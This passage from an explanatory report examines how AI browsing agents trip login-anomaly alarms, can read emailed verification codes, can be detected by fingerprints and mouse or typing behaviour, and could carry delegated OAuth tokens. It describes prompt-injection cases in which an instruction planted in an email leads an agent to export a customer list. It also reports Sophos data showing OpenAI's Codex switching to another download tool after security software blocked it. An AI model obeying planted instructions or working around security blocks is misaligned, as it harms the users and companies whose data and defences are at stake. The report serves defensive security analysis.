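| Logins by agents | 0 | 20,000 |
| False alarms from people | about 2,000 | about 1,600 |
| False alarms from agents | 0 | 10,000 |
| Thieves caught | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are thieves | 1 in 201 | 1 in 1,161 |

The number of alarms rises almost sixfold, although the service has no more thieves than before. If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, the daily work would grow from about 167 hours to 967. The example also favors the detector by assuming 10 takeovers a day. At Telenor's rate of known takeovers, this service would have fewer than one.

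A service that limits how many logins it challenges would catch fewer thieves. Suppose it challenges only the most suspicious tenth of logins, as in the LinkedIn tests. In the example, agents that trip the location rule account for a tenth of all logins. If they scored higher than the thieves, the service would challenge all of them and no thieves.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tested a way to find unapproved agents on company computers, explains why unusual activity is poor evidence here. Security software learns from malicious behaviour, but an agent does what its user asked, with the user's rights. The paper argues that a company should instead ask whether it has authorized the tool, which depends on identity and policy and can't be inferred from behaviour. This reasoning applies only to an agent that follows its user, because an agent under prompt injection uses the same rights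 to carry out someone else's instructions.

False alarms at login burden users as well as analysts. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) examined 1.2 million challenges that Google gave to legitimate users. In 52% of cases the user failed to log in at that attempt, though 97% got into their account within a short time. Google (2019) says it doesn't challenge every login because challenges add friction and risk locking users out. These figures predate browsing agents, so the 52% failure rate may not apply to them. An agent challenged in the middle of the night may have to wait until its user wakes up.

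### Why a local agent raises no location alarm

If Dana's agent ran on her laptop, its requests would reach the sales database from her usual address in Berlin, so a travel rule would have no second location to compare. An agent in her own browser might not log in at all, since it can use her existing session, and then the service would have no new login to score.

The same assistant can reach a user's data directly from the user's device or through its provider's servers. Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* describes software that lets the assistant Claude read an employee's Outlook mail and files by calling Microsoft directly from the employee's device. Anthropic also offers a remote connector that has the same reading and search tools but passes the data through Anthropic's servers in the United States. Dana's employer could change where the requests appear to come from by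 switching connectors, without changing what Claude does with her mail.

The lack of an alarm is convenient for Dana, but it would also help an attacker who took control of her agent through a planted instruction. *Beyond Zero* suggests that companies might skip the security-key check when the same person appears at the same hour in the same place. A local agent that starts work when Dana does would meet that condition. The proposal would bring the check back if behaviour departed from the baseline, but the account's location would not change, so the security team would have to notice a change in its behaviour.

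### When the agent can answer the check

A further check is useful only to the extent that it is hard to pass without the user. Suppose the expense service flags a login from Virginia as suspicious and emails Dana a six-digit code. If her agent can read her mail, it can enter the code while she is asleep. The correct code shows that whoever is logging in can read Dana's mailbox, which was fair evidence that it was Dana before her agent had access too.

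Existing products already contain the parts needed for this. Claude can read Outlook mail through either of Anthropic's connectors, and OpenAI's examples for its cloud browser include tracking a package with details from a connected email account. Browser Use, a platform for running browser agents, goes furthest by giving each session an email inbox by default, from which the agent can read login codes automatically. The inbox belongs to the agent, so it only helps with accounts that send their codes there. In OpenAI's documented procedure, the user enters the code herself.

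An emailed code stops a thief who has Dana's password and nothing else. It offers much less protection against someone who controls her agent or has stolen its token for her mail. Doerfler and colleagues pointed out before agents existed that a code sent to a backup address is only as safe as that mailbox. In their study, questions about the user stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks, and an agent with years of Dana's mail could probably answer many of them.

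Checks tied to a device are harder to defeat. In the same study, prompts on the user's phone blocked 99% of phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones, compared with 96% and 76% for codes sent by text message. At the time of the study, if the user had registered a usable phone or other device, Google relied on that device and did not fall back on email. Because an agent in Virginia can't tap a button on a phone in Berlin, this practice also makes sense for accounts with agents.

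But a tap on the phone shows only that Dana approved a login, not whether she or her agent will use the session or what she expects the agent to do. Similarly, the security-key touch in *Beyond Zero* confirms that the administrator is present, but the administrator may not know that the agent has just read a planted instruction.

Dana's approval can also look suspicious. One Microsoft detection compares the location of the device that requests a login with that of the device that approves it, because a large distance may mean that a phisher has tricked the user. When Dana's phone in Berlin approves her agent's login from Virginia, the distance is the same as if a phisher in Virginia had requested it. A successful login can also reduce the checks on later ones. Doerfler and colleagues note that Google's system would not challenge a phisher again after one successful login.

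### Simple remedies and their costs

A service could exempt all cloud networks from its location rules. In the base-rate example, this would remove up to 10,000 false alarms a day, but it would also exempt every thief who rents a cloud server. Elastic therefore warns against a blanket exemption and advises a company to exempt a specific network only after confirming that its employees log in from there. Datadog, which also sells security monitoring, made a similarly narrow change in September 2025, when it excluded corporate VPNs and the service accounts of the password manager 1Password from its travel rule.

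Exempting only the agent's provider also exempts a thief who rents a server from that provider. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes a narrower exemption. The cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can admit ChatGPT without admitting everyone else on its network. This keeps out a thief using an ordinary rented server, but not one who enters Dana's stolen password in ChatGPT's cloud browser, because those requests carry a valid signature too.

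Loosening the threshold would let in more attackers. To let the agent's first login through without a code, the service in the worked example would have to set its threshold above 20. It would then also admit a stranger from any network that Dana had never used and that carried less than 2% of all logins. Nearly every network in the world would qualify, because at most 50 can each carry 2% or more. The Telenor figures show the same tradeoff on real data. For users with 12 earlier logins, blocking 90% of targeted attackers instead of 99% cut checks by two thirds but let through ten times as many of those attackers.

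Many sites already block automated browsers instead. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) scanned the 10,000 most popular sites with four browser setups. Blocking rates were highest at sites served by Cloudflare (37%) and Akamai (26%), two companies that deliver and protect other companies' websites. Rates were between 0% and 16% at sites whose providers don't turn on bot detection by default. The study tested research crawlers, not agents inside users' accounts, so these are not the rates Dana's agent would face.

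Blocking keeps an agent's logins out of the history, but it also turns away customers who have a legitimate use for an agent. OpenAI warns that a site may refuse its cloud browser even when it works normally in the user's own browser. Blocking also doesn't keep out a determined attacker. For one common type of automated browser, 75% of the blocks depended only on the descriptive headers sent with each request, which an attacker can change, and blocking automated browsers doesn't stop a human thief who uses an ordinary one. A site that blocks cloud agents may also push people towards local ones, which are harder to recognize. Of the three remedies, a narrow exemption for a signed agent does the least harm, though it leaves Dana's history as mixed as before.

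### What anyone has measured

No one appears to have published measurements of how often agents trigger false alarms at login or lock users out of their accounts. In the example above, half of agent logins trip the location rule, but that figure is an assumption. The true rate could be much lower if most people use local agents or access tokens.

The closest field evidence comes from software that monitors employees' computers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analysed seven days of data from Sophos customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Counted by the number of machines affected, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the agent activity that Sophos' software blocked, and rules against running suspicious programs for 28.8%. Sophos doesn't report how many agents were running, so these shares can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

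Many of the blocks involved agents decrypting login data stored in a browser, apparently to automate a browsing session. In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads. After Sophos blocked several attempts, the agent switched to a second such tool, which Sophos also blocked. Trying one method after another had been a good sign of a human intruder, but Sophos now finds that harmless agents do it routinely.

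Sophos says the change is not yet large. It does not consider every such block a mistake, because decrypting stored credentials is risky whoever does it. It has already adjusted one rule, written more than five years ago to catch disguised commands, because agents often format their commands in ways that resemble disguised ones.

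## Telling an agent's session from its user's by behaviour

If the sales database could identify the sessions that came from Dana's agent, it could keep them out of her history and stop treating them as signs of theft. Some agents voluntarily identify themselves to sites. For the rest, a service has to work out from the traffic whether a person or a program is acting. This is hardest when the agent runs in Dana's own browser.

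### Connections, headers and browser properties

A service gets its first clues before the page loads. To set up an encrypted connection, a browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the list's contents and order depend on the software. The service can shorten the list to a code, called a fingerprint, and compare it with those of known programs.

This works well against simple scripts that fetch pages without a browser, but an agent running in ordinary Chrome sends Chrome's usual list. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to test sites in early 2026 and found that Claude for Chrome produced the same connection fingerprints as a person using the same browser version (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026).

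Cloud agents are easier to recognize by address, but not reliably. ChatGPT's agent always connected from one network, and a reputation service labelled 88% of its addresses as data centres. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern each spread their visits over more than 30 networks. The service labelled only 1% or 2% of their addresses as data centres, because both companies offer to route traffic through home internet connections in the United States. A rule that flags data-centre addresses would miss most of these visits, though one that flags impossible travel might catch them.

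Each request also carries headers, lines of text that describe details such as the browser, the preferred language and the reason for the request. Automation software sometimes gets these wrong. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of requests from Browser Use contained headers that contradicted each other in ways an ordinary browser's never would. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents in the study sent no preferred language and identified their browser as "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. An agent working in Dana's own Chrome window would not normally send that label.

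Once a page has loaded, its scripts can read the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. Some agents report odd combinations. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. Skyvern reported New York time on a Mac where the other agents reported Los Angeles time. But most local agents reported the properties of the computer they ran on, and three of them (Atlas, Browser Use and Claude) were indistinguishable on the same Mac.

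Fayolle and colleagues could tell every agent from a human visitor when they combined the layers, even though the local agents and the people used the same computers. That is encouraging for services, but there were only two of those computers, both belonging to the researchers, and real customers use thousands of different setups.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

A page script can also record how a visitor uses the mouse and keyboard. In Wang and colleagues' study, people moved the pointer along a continuous path. All seven agents produced a single movement at the moment of each click, so the pointer seemed to jump from one button to the next.

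Their typing was just as distinctive. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages into text fields. Claude for Chrome normally changed a field's contents without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus sent keystrokes, but on average only one to ten milliseconds apart. People left much longer and more varied gaps between keystrokes, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

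Scrolling distinguishes agents from people less clearly. The agents moved down a page in jumps, either straight to the target item or in a series of short bursts. People generally scrolled for longer and less regularly, but ChatGPT Agent on average scrolled further and for longer than people did.

Overall speed is less useful than typing for identifying an agent. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, compared shopping visits by people, agents and bots (programs that follow fixed rules). The median time from the first request to the last was 39 seconds for people and 44 for agents. The agents waited a median of 3.2 seconds between requests, compared with 0.6 for people. A service that looked only for unusually fast visitors would find the bots, which finished in about four seconds, but miss the agents.

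In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) designed four measurements to capture the rhythm of an agent's pauses while the model chooses its next step. Their classifier still caught every agent after they removed all four. It needed only two measurements, the rate of pointer movements and the variation in how long each click lasted.

The agents in this study used Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, to carry out the model's decisions. When a person reaches for a button, the mouse sends a stream of small movements. When Playwright clicks a button, most of that stream is missing, and every click lasts about the same time. Both signs come from the automation software, so the detector would recognize it whether or not a language model was controlling it.

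### Four experiments

The table compares the four studies that measured behaviour. Each class of visitor, such as "human" or "Claude", has an F1 score, which combines the share of that class the detector finds with the share of its identifications of that class that are correct. A score of 1 means no errors.

| Study (2026) | Agents | People | Tasks | Results on complete sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
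| Wang and colleagues, May | Seven, with 1,000 trials each | 56 students | Booking a flight, shopping, posting in a forum | F1 of 0.82 from browser properties, 0.999 from behaviour |
| Kang and colleagues, June | Six, with 30 runs each | 30 | Seven short test pages | F1 of 0.74 from connections, 0.79 from headers, 1.00 from behaviour |
| Choudhary and colleagues, July | One, with 1,025 sessions | Recordings from a public dataset | Ten web tasks for the agent, CAPTCHAs for the people | F1 of 1.00 for agents once the classifier had an "agent" class |
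| Xu and Li, October | Three, with 216 visits in all | 12, with 72 visits in all | Shopping for three products | All 24 human test visits recognized |

Most of the errors that Wang and colleagues describe were confusions between one agent and another, so the score of 0.82 does not mean that the classifier missed about a fifth of agents. Such confusions matter little to a service that only needs to detect whether a person is present. However, the students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers', so the classifier could have separated people from agents partly by learning which computers belonged to the laboratory. That would not help with Dana, whose agent may use her laptop.

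Kang and colleagues used the opposite arrangement, in which all 30 people shared one laptop that belonged to the researchers. Connections alone gave an F1 score of 0.97 for recognizing people, but part of this could have come from recognizing the laptop. The score fell to 0.84 after the researchers removed features that might reveal the machine. The score from behaviour stayed at 1.00, so it is the better evidence for a case like Dana's.

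This study also shows why combining layers helps. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical connections and headers, so the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from either its connections or its headers. Their mouse and keyboard use differed enough for the classifier to tell them apart without error. With every layer combined, it identified all the visitors correctly.

### Two classes or three

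Choudhary and colleagues trained four standard classifiers to label sessions as "human" or "bot", without any agent sessions in the training data. They then tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three classifiers labelled 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth labelled them all as bots.

The researchers then trained three types of classifier with a third class, "agent". In ten runs of each type, with different random samples, none failed to label an agent as one or labelled anything else as an agent. The researchers conclude that the two-class design was at fault, because it had no correct label for an agent.

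Adding the third class also gave the classifiers their first examples of agents, and those examples alone might have removed most of the errors. The researchers note that a two-class detector trained to count agents as bots would catch them. The fourth classifier caught every agent without any examples, though the researchers attribute this to luck, because bots and agents happened to share features such as missing scroll events. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a third label is useful in practice because it lets a site block bots while admitting agents.

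A further weakness is that the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who neither typed nor scrolled, while the agent filled in forms and read long pages. The classifier could therefore have learned to tell the tasks apart rather than people from agents. This is unlikely, because it still made no errors about agents when the researchers removed every measurement linked to typing or scrolling. But the human and agent sessions also came from different recording systems, and the test can't rule out that the classifier detected that difference. The bots were synthetic. This affects how well the classifier separates bots from people, but not the 39.1% figure, which is based on real human and agent data.

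### From the laboratory to Dana's session

The near-perfect scores come from detectors trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight. Adding browser properties brought the scores back above 0.93, but the test agents ran on the same machines as in training. A bank would be unwise to rely on that result, because its customers' agents run on machines it has never seen.

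Agents also change, and none of the studies tested whether a detector trained on one version of an agent recognizes the next. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse over time. Choudhary and colleagues believe that other tools built on the same browser control system as Playwright would leave similar traces, but have not tested this. A developer could accidentally remove a trace that detectors rely on in a routine update, and some developers deliberately try to make their agents look human, so detectors will need continual retraining.

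The samples are too small to show that errors are rare. Kang and colleagues' classifier recognized all 30 people, but a detector that mistook one person in 20 for an agent would still get all 30 right about a fifth of the time. On a busy site, such a detector would mislabel thousands of people a day. Xu and Li used a stricter test, with people whose visits had not been used for training, but the 24 visits came from only four people.

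A detector also needs time. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests, compared with 1.00 on full sessions. The early score is still well above chance, since the classifier had to choose among ten classes (six agents, three web crawlers and people). In Wang and colleagues' study, the score from behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes, or about one minute with browser properties added. Dana's agent might export a customer list in less time than that.

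Each laboratory session had only one participant, which is the most important difference from real use. Dana might read customer records for ten minutes, ask her agent to update three of them, and then take over again. A detector that averaged the whole session would measure mostly human behaviour, while one that classified each minute separately would have less evidence for each decision. None of the four studies tested such a handover.

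Cloudflare has data on sessions like this. Wang and colleagues tested its free bot protection in their May study, and it fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots. The result is weak evidence of how well Cloudflare's current products work. On 13 July, Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced a new system that scores behaviour across a whole session.

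Precursor adds a script to a site's pages. According to Elmore and Wolters in *Introducing Precursor*, the script records pointer movement, typing rhythm, and whether the page is visible, but not which keys the visitor presses. Cloudflare's servers look for patterns that are hard to fake for long. For example, a person's hand trembles slightly and tends to move the mouse in an arc, while automated pointers often follow straight lines or perfect curves. The evidence accumulates over the session, so a visitor can't clear it by reloading the page.

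A few weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, counted 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours. They write that behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back within one session, as when a shopper lets an assistant handle the checkout. This supports the worry about mixed sessions, although they don't say how many sessions shift or how often Precursor is wrong. Cloudflare would have trouble measuring Precursor's error rate on a live site, because it usually has no independent record of whether a person or an agent was clicking.

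Behavioural detection also works only in a browser. If Dana's agent reads her mail with an access token or exports records with an API key, it loads no page and moves no pointer. The service can then examine only the connection, the headers and the pattern of requests, and ordinary programs use the same interfaces.

### People whose input looks automated

Everyday software can produce some of the same signs as an agent. A password manager may fill in Dana's login details without any keystrokes, much as Claude for Chrome fills in a form. Someone who dictates an email enters long passages without typing them, and someone who uses a screen reader may never touch a mouse. The screen reader user would look unusual on both measurements that sufficed for Choudhary and colleagues, because they would produce few pointer movements and few mouse clicks to time.

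None of the four studies set out to test password managers or assistive technology, so they do not show how often a detector would mistake people who use these tools for agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the students in their study do not represent the full range of human behaviour.

Comparing many signals, as Cloudflare does, should reduce the risk but could introduce other errors. For example, Elmore and Wolters describe checking that keyboard activity occurs only while a text field is active. People who navigate by keyboard constantly press keys outside text fields, so the check would have to allow for them. Until someone measures these errors, a service that ended sessions on behavioural evidence alone could lock disabled customers out of their accounts. Asking for another proof of identity would do less harm, as long as the customer can provide it.

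### Whose agent is it?

Suppose all these problems were solved and the sales database could detect every agent without error. It still couldn't decide which sessions to allow.

| What happens in Dana's account | What a perfect detector reports | Did Dana authorize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana exports the customer list | A person | Yes |
| A thief with her password exports it by hand | A person | No |
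| Her agent exports it at her request | An agent | Yes |
| Her agent exports it because of a planted instruction in an email | An agent | No |
| A thief with her password has the same kind of agent export it | An agent | No |

The detector gives the same report for the last three rows. More detail wouldn't help much. A classifier that can name the product would label all three "Claude", for example, because the regular behaviour that makes a product recognizable also makes one customer's copy look like another's. In the fourth row, the agent does belong to Dana, so even proof of that would not be enough.

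A report of "a person" also doesn't mean that the person is Dana, and Precursor doesn't try to establish this. Elmore and Wolters say that Cloudflare does not tie its behavioural signals to user accounts or lasting profiles. This protects visitors' privacy, but it also means the system compares Dana with people in general, not with her own past behaviour.

Xu and Li propose an access rule under which a service would allow an operation only if the evidence that the visitor is an agent reached a set score and the visitor also passed a separate check of its identity and permissions. They point out that the identity and permissions check can't replace the score, because a simple script can use valid credentials too. Nor can the score replace that check, because strong evidence that the visitor is an agent doesn't establish its permissions.

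Detecting an agent is most informative when the service expects the user not to have one. If a customer has told her bank that she never uses an agent, or her employer forbids them, a session that looks automated is a good reason to contact her. If she does use one, the session could be her own agent's or a thief's, and the bank needs other evidence of what she agreed to.

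## Impersonation and delegation: tokens that name both user and agent

An access token can provide part of that evidence by identifying the agent separately from the user. A service that receives such a token doesn't have to infer from mouse movements that an agent is acting.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, defines impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the agent has Dana's rights within some defined area, and services in that area can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, so the service can identify it as an agent using rights Dana has lent it.

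Impersonation and delegation differ in whether the service can identify the agent from the token, not in how much the agent may do. Jones and colleagues note that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. An agent whose token lets it read three customer records for five minutes is still impersonating Dana if the token names only her.

### One export, two kinds of token

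Suppose Dana asks her agent for the customer list, and the agent sends the sales database an export request with Dana's own token attached. The database finds her name in the token, confirms that she may export the list, and returns the file, just as it would if she had clicked the button herself. Her employer can't set a rule for agents because the database can't distinguish their requests from those of users.

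Suppose the agent makes the same call with a token that names both Dana and the agent. The database can then identify the agent as the caller and Dana as the person who authorized it. Her employer could let employees export the whole list but limit agents to 100 records, or it could block the agent while Dana keeps working. The database could also log both names and keep a separate baseline for the agent.

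Neither token records why the agent requested the list. The token that identifies both parties is still valid even if an instruction planted in an email prompted the export. Delegation limits the damage only if the agent's rights are narrower than Dana's, or if someone checks the request.

### How token exchange works

An authorization server issues the tokens. For Dana, this is her company's login system. The exchange that Jones and colleagues describe would go as follows:

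1. Dana logs in, and the login system issues a subject token, which represents her. It may contain a field called "may_act", which lists her agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The agent presents its own credentials and receives an actor token, which represents the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the login system and asks for a new one. It specifies the service it wants to call and the scope it needs, and it authenticates itself.
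4. The login system checks that both tokens are valid. It can also compare the agent with the one listed in "may_act", and it applies the company's policy on which agents may do what.
5. If the request passes, the login system issues the new token and normally tells the agent how long it lasts. If it has granted a different scope from the one requested, it must say so.
6. The agent attaches the new token to its request, and the sales database checks it before exporting anything.

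The agent has to authenticate itself in the third step because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. But the standard makes the actor token optional. If the agent leaves it out, it can only use the new token to impersonate Dana. Even if the agent includes it, the server decides whether the new token will identify both parties. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout its systems, and its services may still receive tokens that don't identify the agent.

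The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a short list of fields that the server signs so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Decoded, the token for Dana's export might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "danas-agent" },
  "scope": "customers.read customers.export",
  "nbf": 1796630400,
  "exp": 1796631000
}
```

- "iss" is the issuer, the server that created and signed the token.
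- "aud" is the audience, the service the token is meant for. If the agent sent this token to the expense site, the site should reject it.
- "sub" is the subject, the user whose authority the agent is using.
- "act" is the actor, the party now using that authority. It has a "sub" field of its own, which identifies the agent.
- "scope" lists the permitted actions, separated by spaces. The sales database defines what each one means.
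- "nbf" (not before) and "exp" (expires) mark the start and end of the token's life, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. This token works from 9:00 to 9:10 in Berlin on 7 December 2026.

If the login system left out the "act" field, the agent would be impersonating Dana when it used the token. The expiry time applies to the whole token, and a separate expiry inside "act" has no meaning under the standard. The scope in this example lets the agent export customer records, but it doesn't specify which customers or where the file may go.

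### What the newer proposals add

Token exchange predates AI agents and leaves many choices to whoever installs it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a more explicit arrangement with three tokens. A user token represents Dana, as in an everyday login, and an agent token describes her agent. Dana then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets the agent's limits and expiry. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal. A service that trusts Dana's login provider can check that all three tokens belong together.

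The agent token can list the agent's limitations as well as its name. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that can only process text. It logs in to a medical portal, skips a specialist's video assessment and produces a diagnosis from the written notes. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

Dana's signature is better evidence of her wishes than a token the server creates by itself. But she needs a signing key and must understand what she is signing, neither of which an ordinary OAuth login requires. The paper presents a design and does not report a trial with users.

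In the OpenID Foundation paper of October 2025, South recommends that services replace impersonation with tokens that identify both the user and the agent. The paper describes cases that existing standards handle badly, but it doesn't define a token format. One proposal it discusses, OpenID Connect for Agents, would standardize the fields that describe an agent's identity and capabilities, so that each service doesn't have to interpret every vendor's format.

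Much of the remaining work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which lapses after six months unless renewed. A draft has more standing once a working group adopts it, and it needs the approval of the IETF's steering group to become a standard. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, a status list from June 2026, included 46 related documents that the OAuth working group had not adopted, ten of which had "agent" or "agentic" in their titles.

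An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025), proposed that the request for Dana's approval name the agent seeking access. After she clicks "allow", the server returns a one-time code, and the agent has to present its own credentials to exchange the code for a token. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) proposed another way for agents to obtain tokens on behalf of users. Both drafts have lapsed.

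*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further by combining existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The draft, whose authors include staff of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, puts the user in the "sub" field and the agent in "client_id", an existing field for the software that requested the token. It also says that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that a planted instruction can't trick it into revealing them, though such an instruction could still make the agent misuse them.

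Transaction tokens apply after the sales database accepts a request. If the programs that make up a large service pass the agent's access token among themselves, it may end up in a log file, where a thief could find it and use it to start a different export. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) therefore has the service swap the access token for one tied to a single transaction. The new token fixes details such as the caller's network address and typically lasts a few minutes or less. It works only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules.

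IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds one field for the agent and another for the user. A renamed IETF version puts an agent that works on its own in the "sub" field, which would otherwise name Dana. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, describes the wider problem that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the acting party or to classify it as a person or a program. Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, try to combine several of these extensions.

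Authority also has to pass between companies. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes the general method, and *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) applies it to workplaces. Suppose Dana's agent needs a travel-booking service that already accepts her company's logins. The agent's software sends proof of her login to the company's login system, which returns a signed grant addressed to the booking service. The booking service checks the grant against its own rules and issues an access token. Dana doesn't see an approval screen, because her employer decided in advance to allow the access.

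Parecki and colleagues recommend this only for software that can keep a secret. Other software, which may include an agent on Dana's laptop, should send the user to the usual approval screen. An agent may submit an actor token, but the draft doesn't define how the login system should check it or whether the grant should contain an "act" field. Without those rules, a client could combine Dana's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority.

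They add that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. This seems to conflict with the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which puts the agent in "client_id", although Parecki and Campbell co-wrote both drafts. The two positions are compatible if every agent has its own client identifier. If all customers of an agent product share one, the field identifies the product but not Dana's copy of it.

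The table gives the latest known status of each proposal.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | Published standard since 2020 |
| Three-token delegation (South and colleagues) | Research proposal |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | One author's proposal, as of October 2025 |
| Approval for a specific agent (Dissanayaka and Senarath) | Individual draft, lapsed in February 2026 |
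| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Individual draft, lapsed in April 2026 |
| Agent authentication and authorization (Kasselman and colleagues) | Adopted by an IETF working group, which by November 2026 had replaced it with a draft of its own |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Working group has reached consensus and plans to submit it to the steering group in December 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents (IETF) | Individual draft, not adopted as of June 2026 |
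| Chaining across domains (Campbell and Parecki) | Approved by June 2026, subject to a revision |
| Identity assertions across companies (Parecki and colleagues) | Working-group draft; the May 2026 version was due to lapse on 22 November unless renewed |

The drafts closest to becoming standards solve general problems of passing authority between programs. The parts specific to agents are much less settled.

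### What agents and login systems support

The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach outside tools, originally had no authentication. By October 2025, according to South, it had adopted OAuth 2.1 and required PKCE, which stops a thief who intercepts a login code from exchanging it for a token. These rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the server that offers a tool, but not the calls that server then makes to Salesforce or another service on Dana's behalf. Developers often wrote their own solutions for those calls.

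Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a tool's server exchange the token it receives from the agent for a new one rather than forward it, because forwarding makes theft easier. But South's account of the protocol does not require the new token to identify both Dana and her agent.

Large identity providers had begun to sell products for managing agents. South lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta, and describes such systems as tools for discovering, approving and auditing agents. An agent can be registered in one of these systems and still call services with a token that names only Dana. South does not report that either company had shipped full delegation, and warns that the vendors' systems work poorly together.

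More recently, in May 2026, Parecki (2026) told the OAuth mailing list that several implementers were building parts of the scheme for identity assertions across companies. The scheme still lacks rules for identifying the agent, so a product that supports it doesn't necessarily support delegation as defined here.

Older services may not read the "act" field. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them to check the detailed token and replace it with a credential the service accepts, such as an API key. The gateway can then enforce rules for agents, but the service behind it still can't identify the caller.

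### Agents that start other agents

Dana's agent might ask a second agent to check the customers' addresses before the export. If it passed on its own token, the address checker could export the list too. With token exchange, the main agent can instead request a token for the checker with a smaller scope. The relevant fields would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "address-checker",
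    "act": { "sub": "danas-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "customers.read"
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the agent making the current call, and the inner one identifies the previous agent. Together with "sub", they record the delegation chain from Dana to the address checker. The checker can read customer records but not export them.

The standard allows the server to narrow the scope at each step but leaves that decision to the server's policy. It also requires services to treat the record of earlier agents in the chain as information only. If Dana's employer bans her main agent, the sales database must not use the inner field to refuse the checker's request. Instead, the login system has to refuse the exchange that would create the checker's token.

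The chain itself may not be reliable either. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking a chain over several steps. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain the service receives. A company may reasonably want to hide from outsiders which agents it uses, but hiding them leaves the service with less to check.

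Asking the login system for a token at every step takes time. South describes two alternatives, Macaroons and Biscuits, whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Dana's agent could make a read-only version of its token and hand it over immediately. But if Dana changes her mind, there is no clear way to recall copies already passed to other agents. A company that needs to stop agents quickly is probably better off asking the login system each time.

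### Tasks that outlast the token

A ten-minute token would expire before a nightly export ran again. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several days or weeks. A token that lasted for weeks would be simple to issue, but a thief could use it until it expired.

The alternative is a refresh token, which servers don't usually issue during token exchange, but Jones and colleagues allow it for work that continues while the user is away. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) adds rules for replacing refresh tokens safely and for tying access tokens to their rightful holder.

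South would give the agent a lasting identity that doesn't depend on Dana's session. If the agent needed permission for something she hadn't approved, it could use Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. The agent asks the login system, which sends a notice to Dana's phone, and it can work on other parts of the task until she answers. Kasselman and colleagues support this approach but note that CIBA doesn't fit every case in which a service needs confirmation partway through a task.

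Cancelling Dana's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens that the agent obtained with it, because Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event. If she withdraws her approval at 9:02, the sample token may still work until 9:10. An agent that sends 50 requests a second could make 24,000 in those eight minutes. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. A token that allowed 100 requests would hold the agent to that number even if news of the cancellation arrived late.

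The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a login system notify other services that it has withdrawn access. Kasselman and colleagues would require services that receive these notices to act on them without undue delay. This should work well within one company, but a service that doesn't subscribe to the notices will keep accepting the token. Renewing a token also doesn't show that Dana still wants the job done.

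### Agents that serve a team

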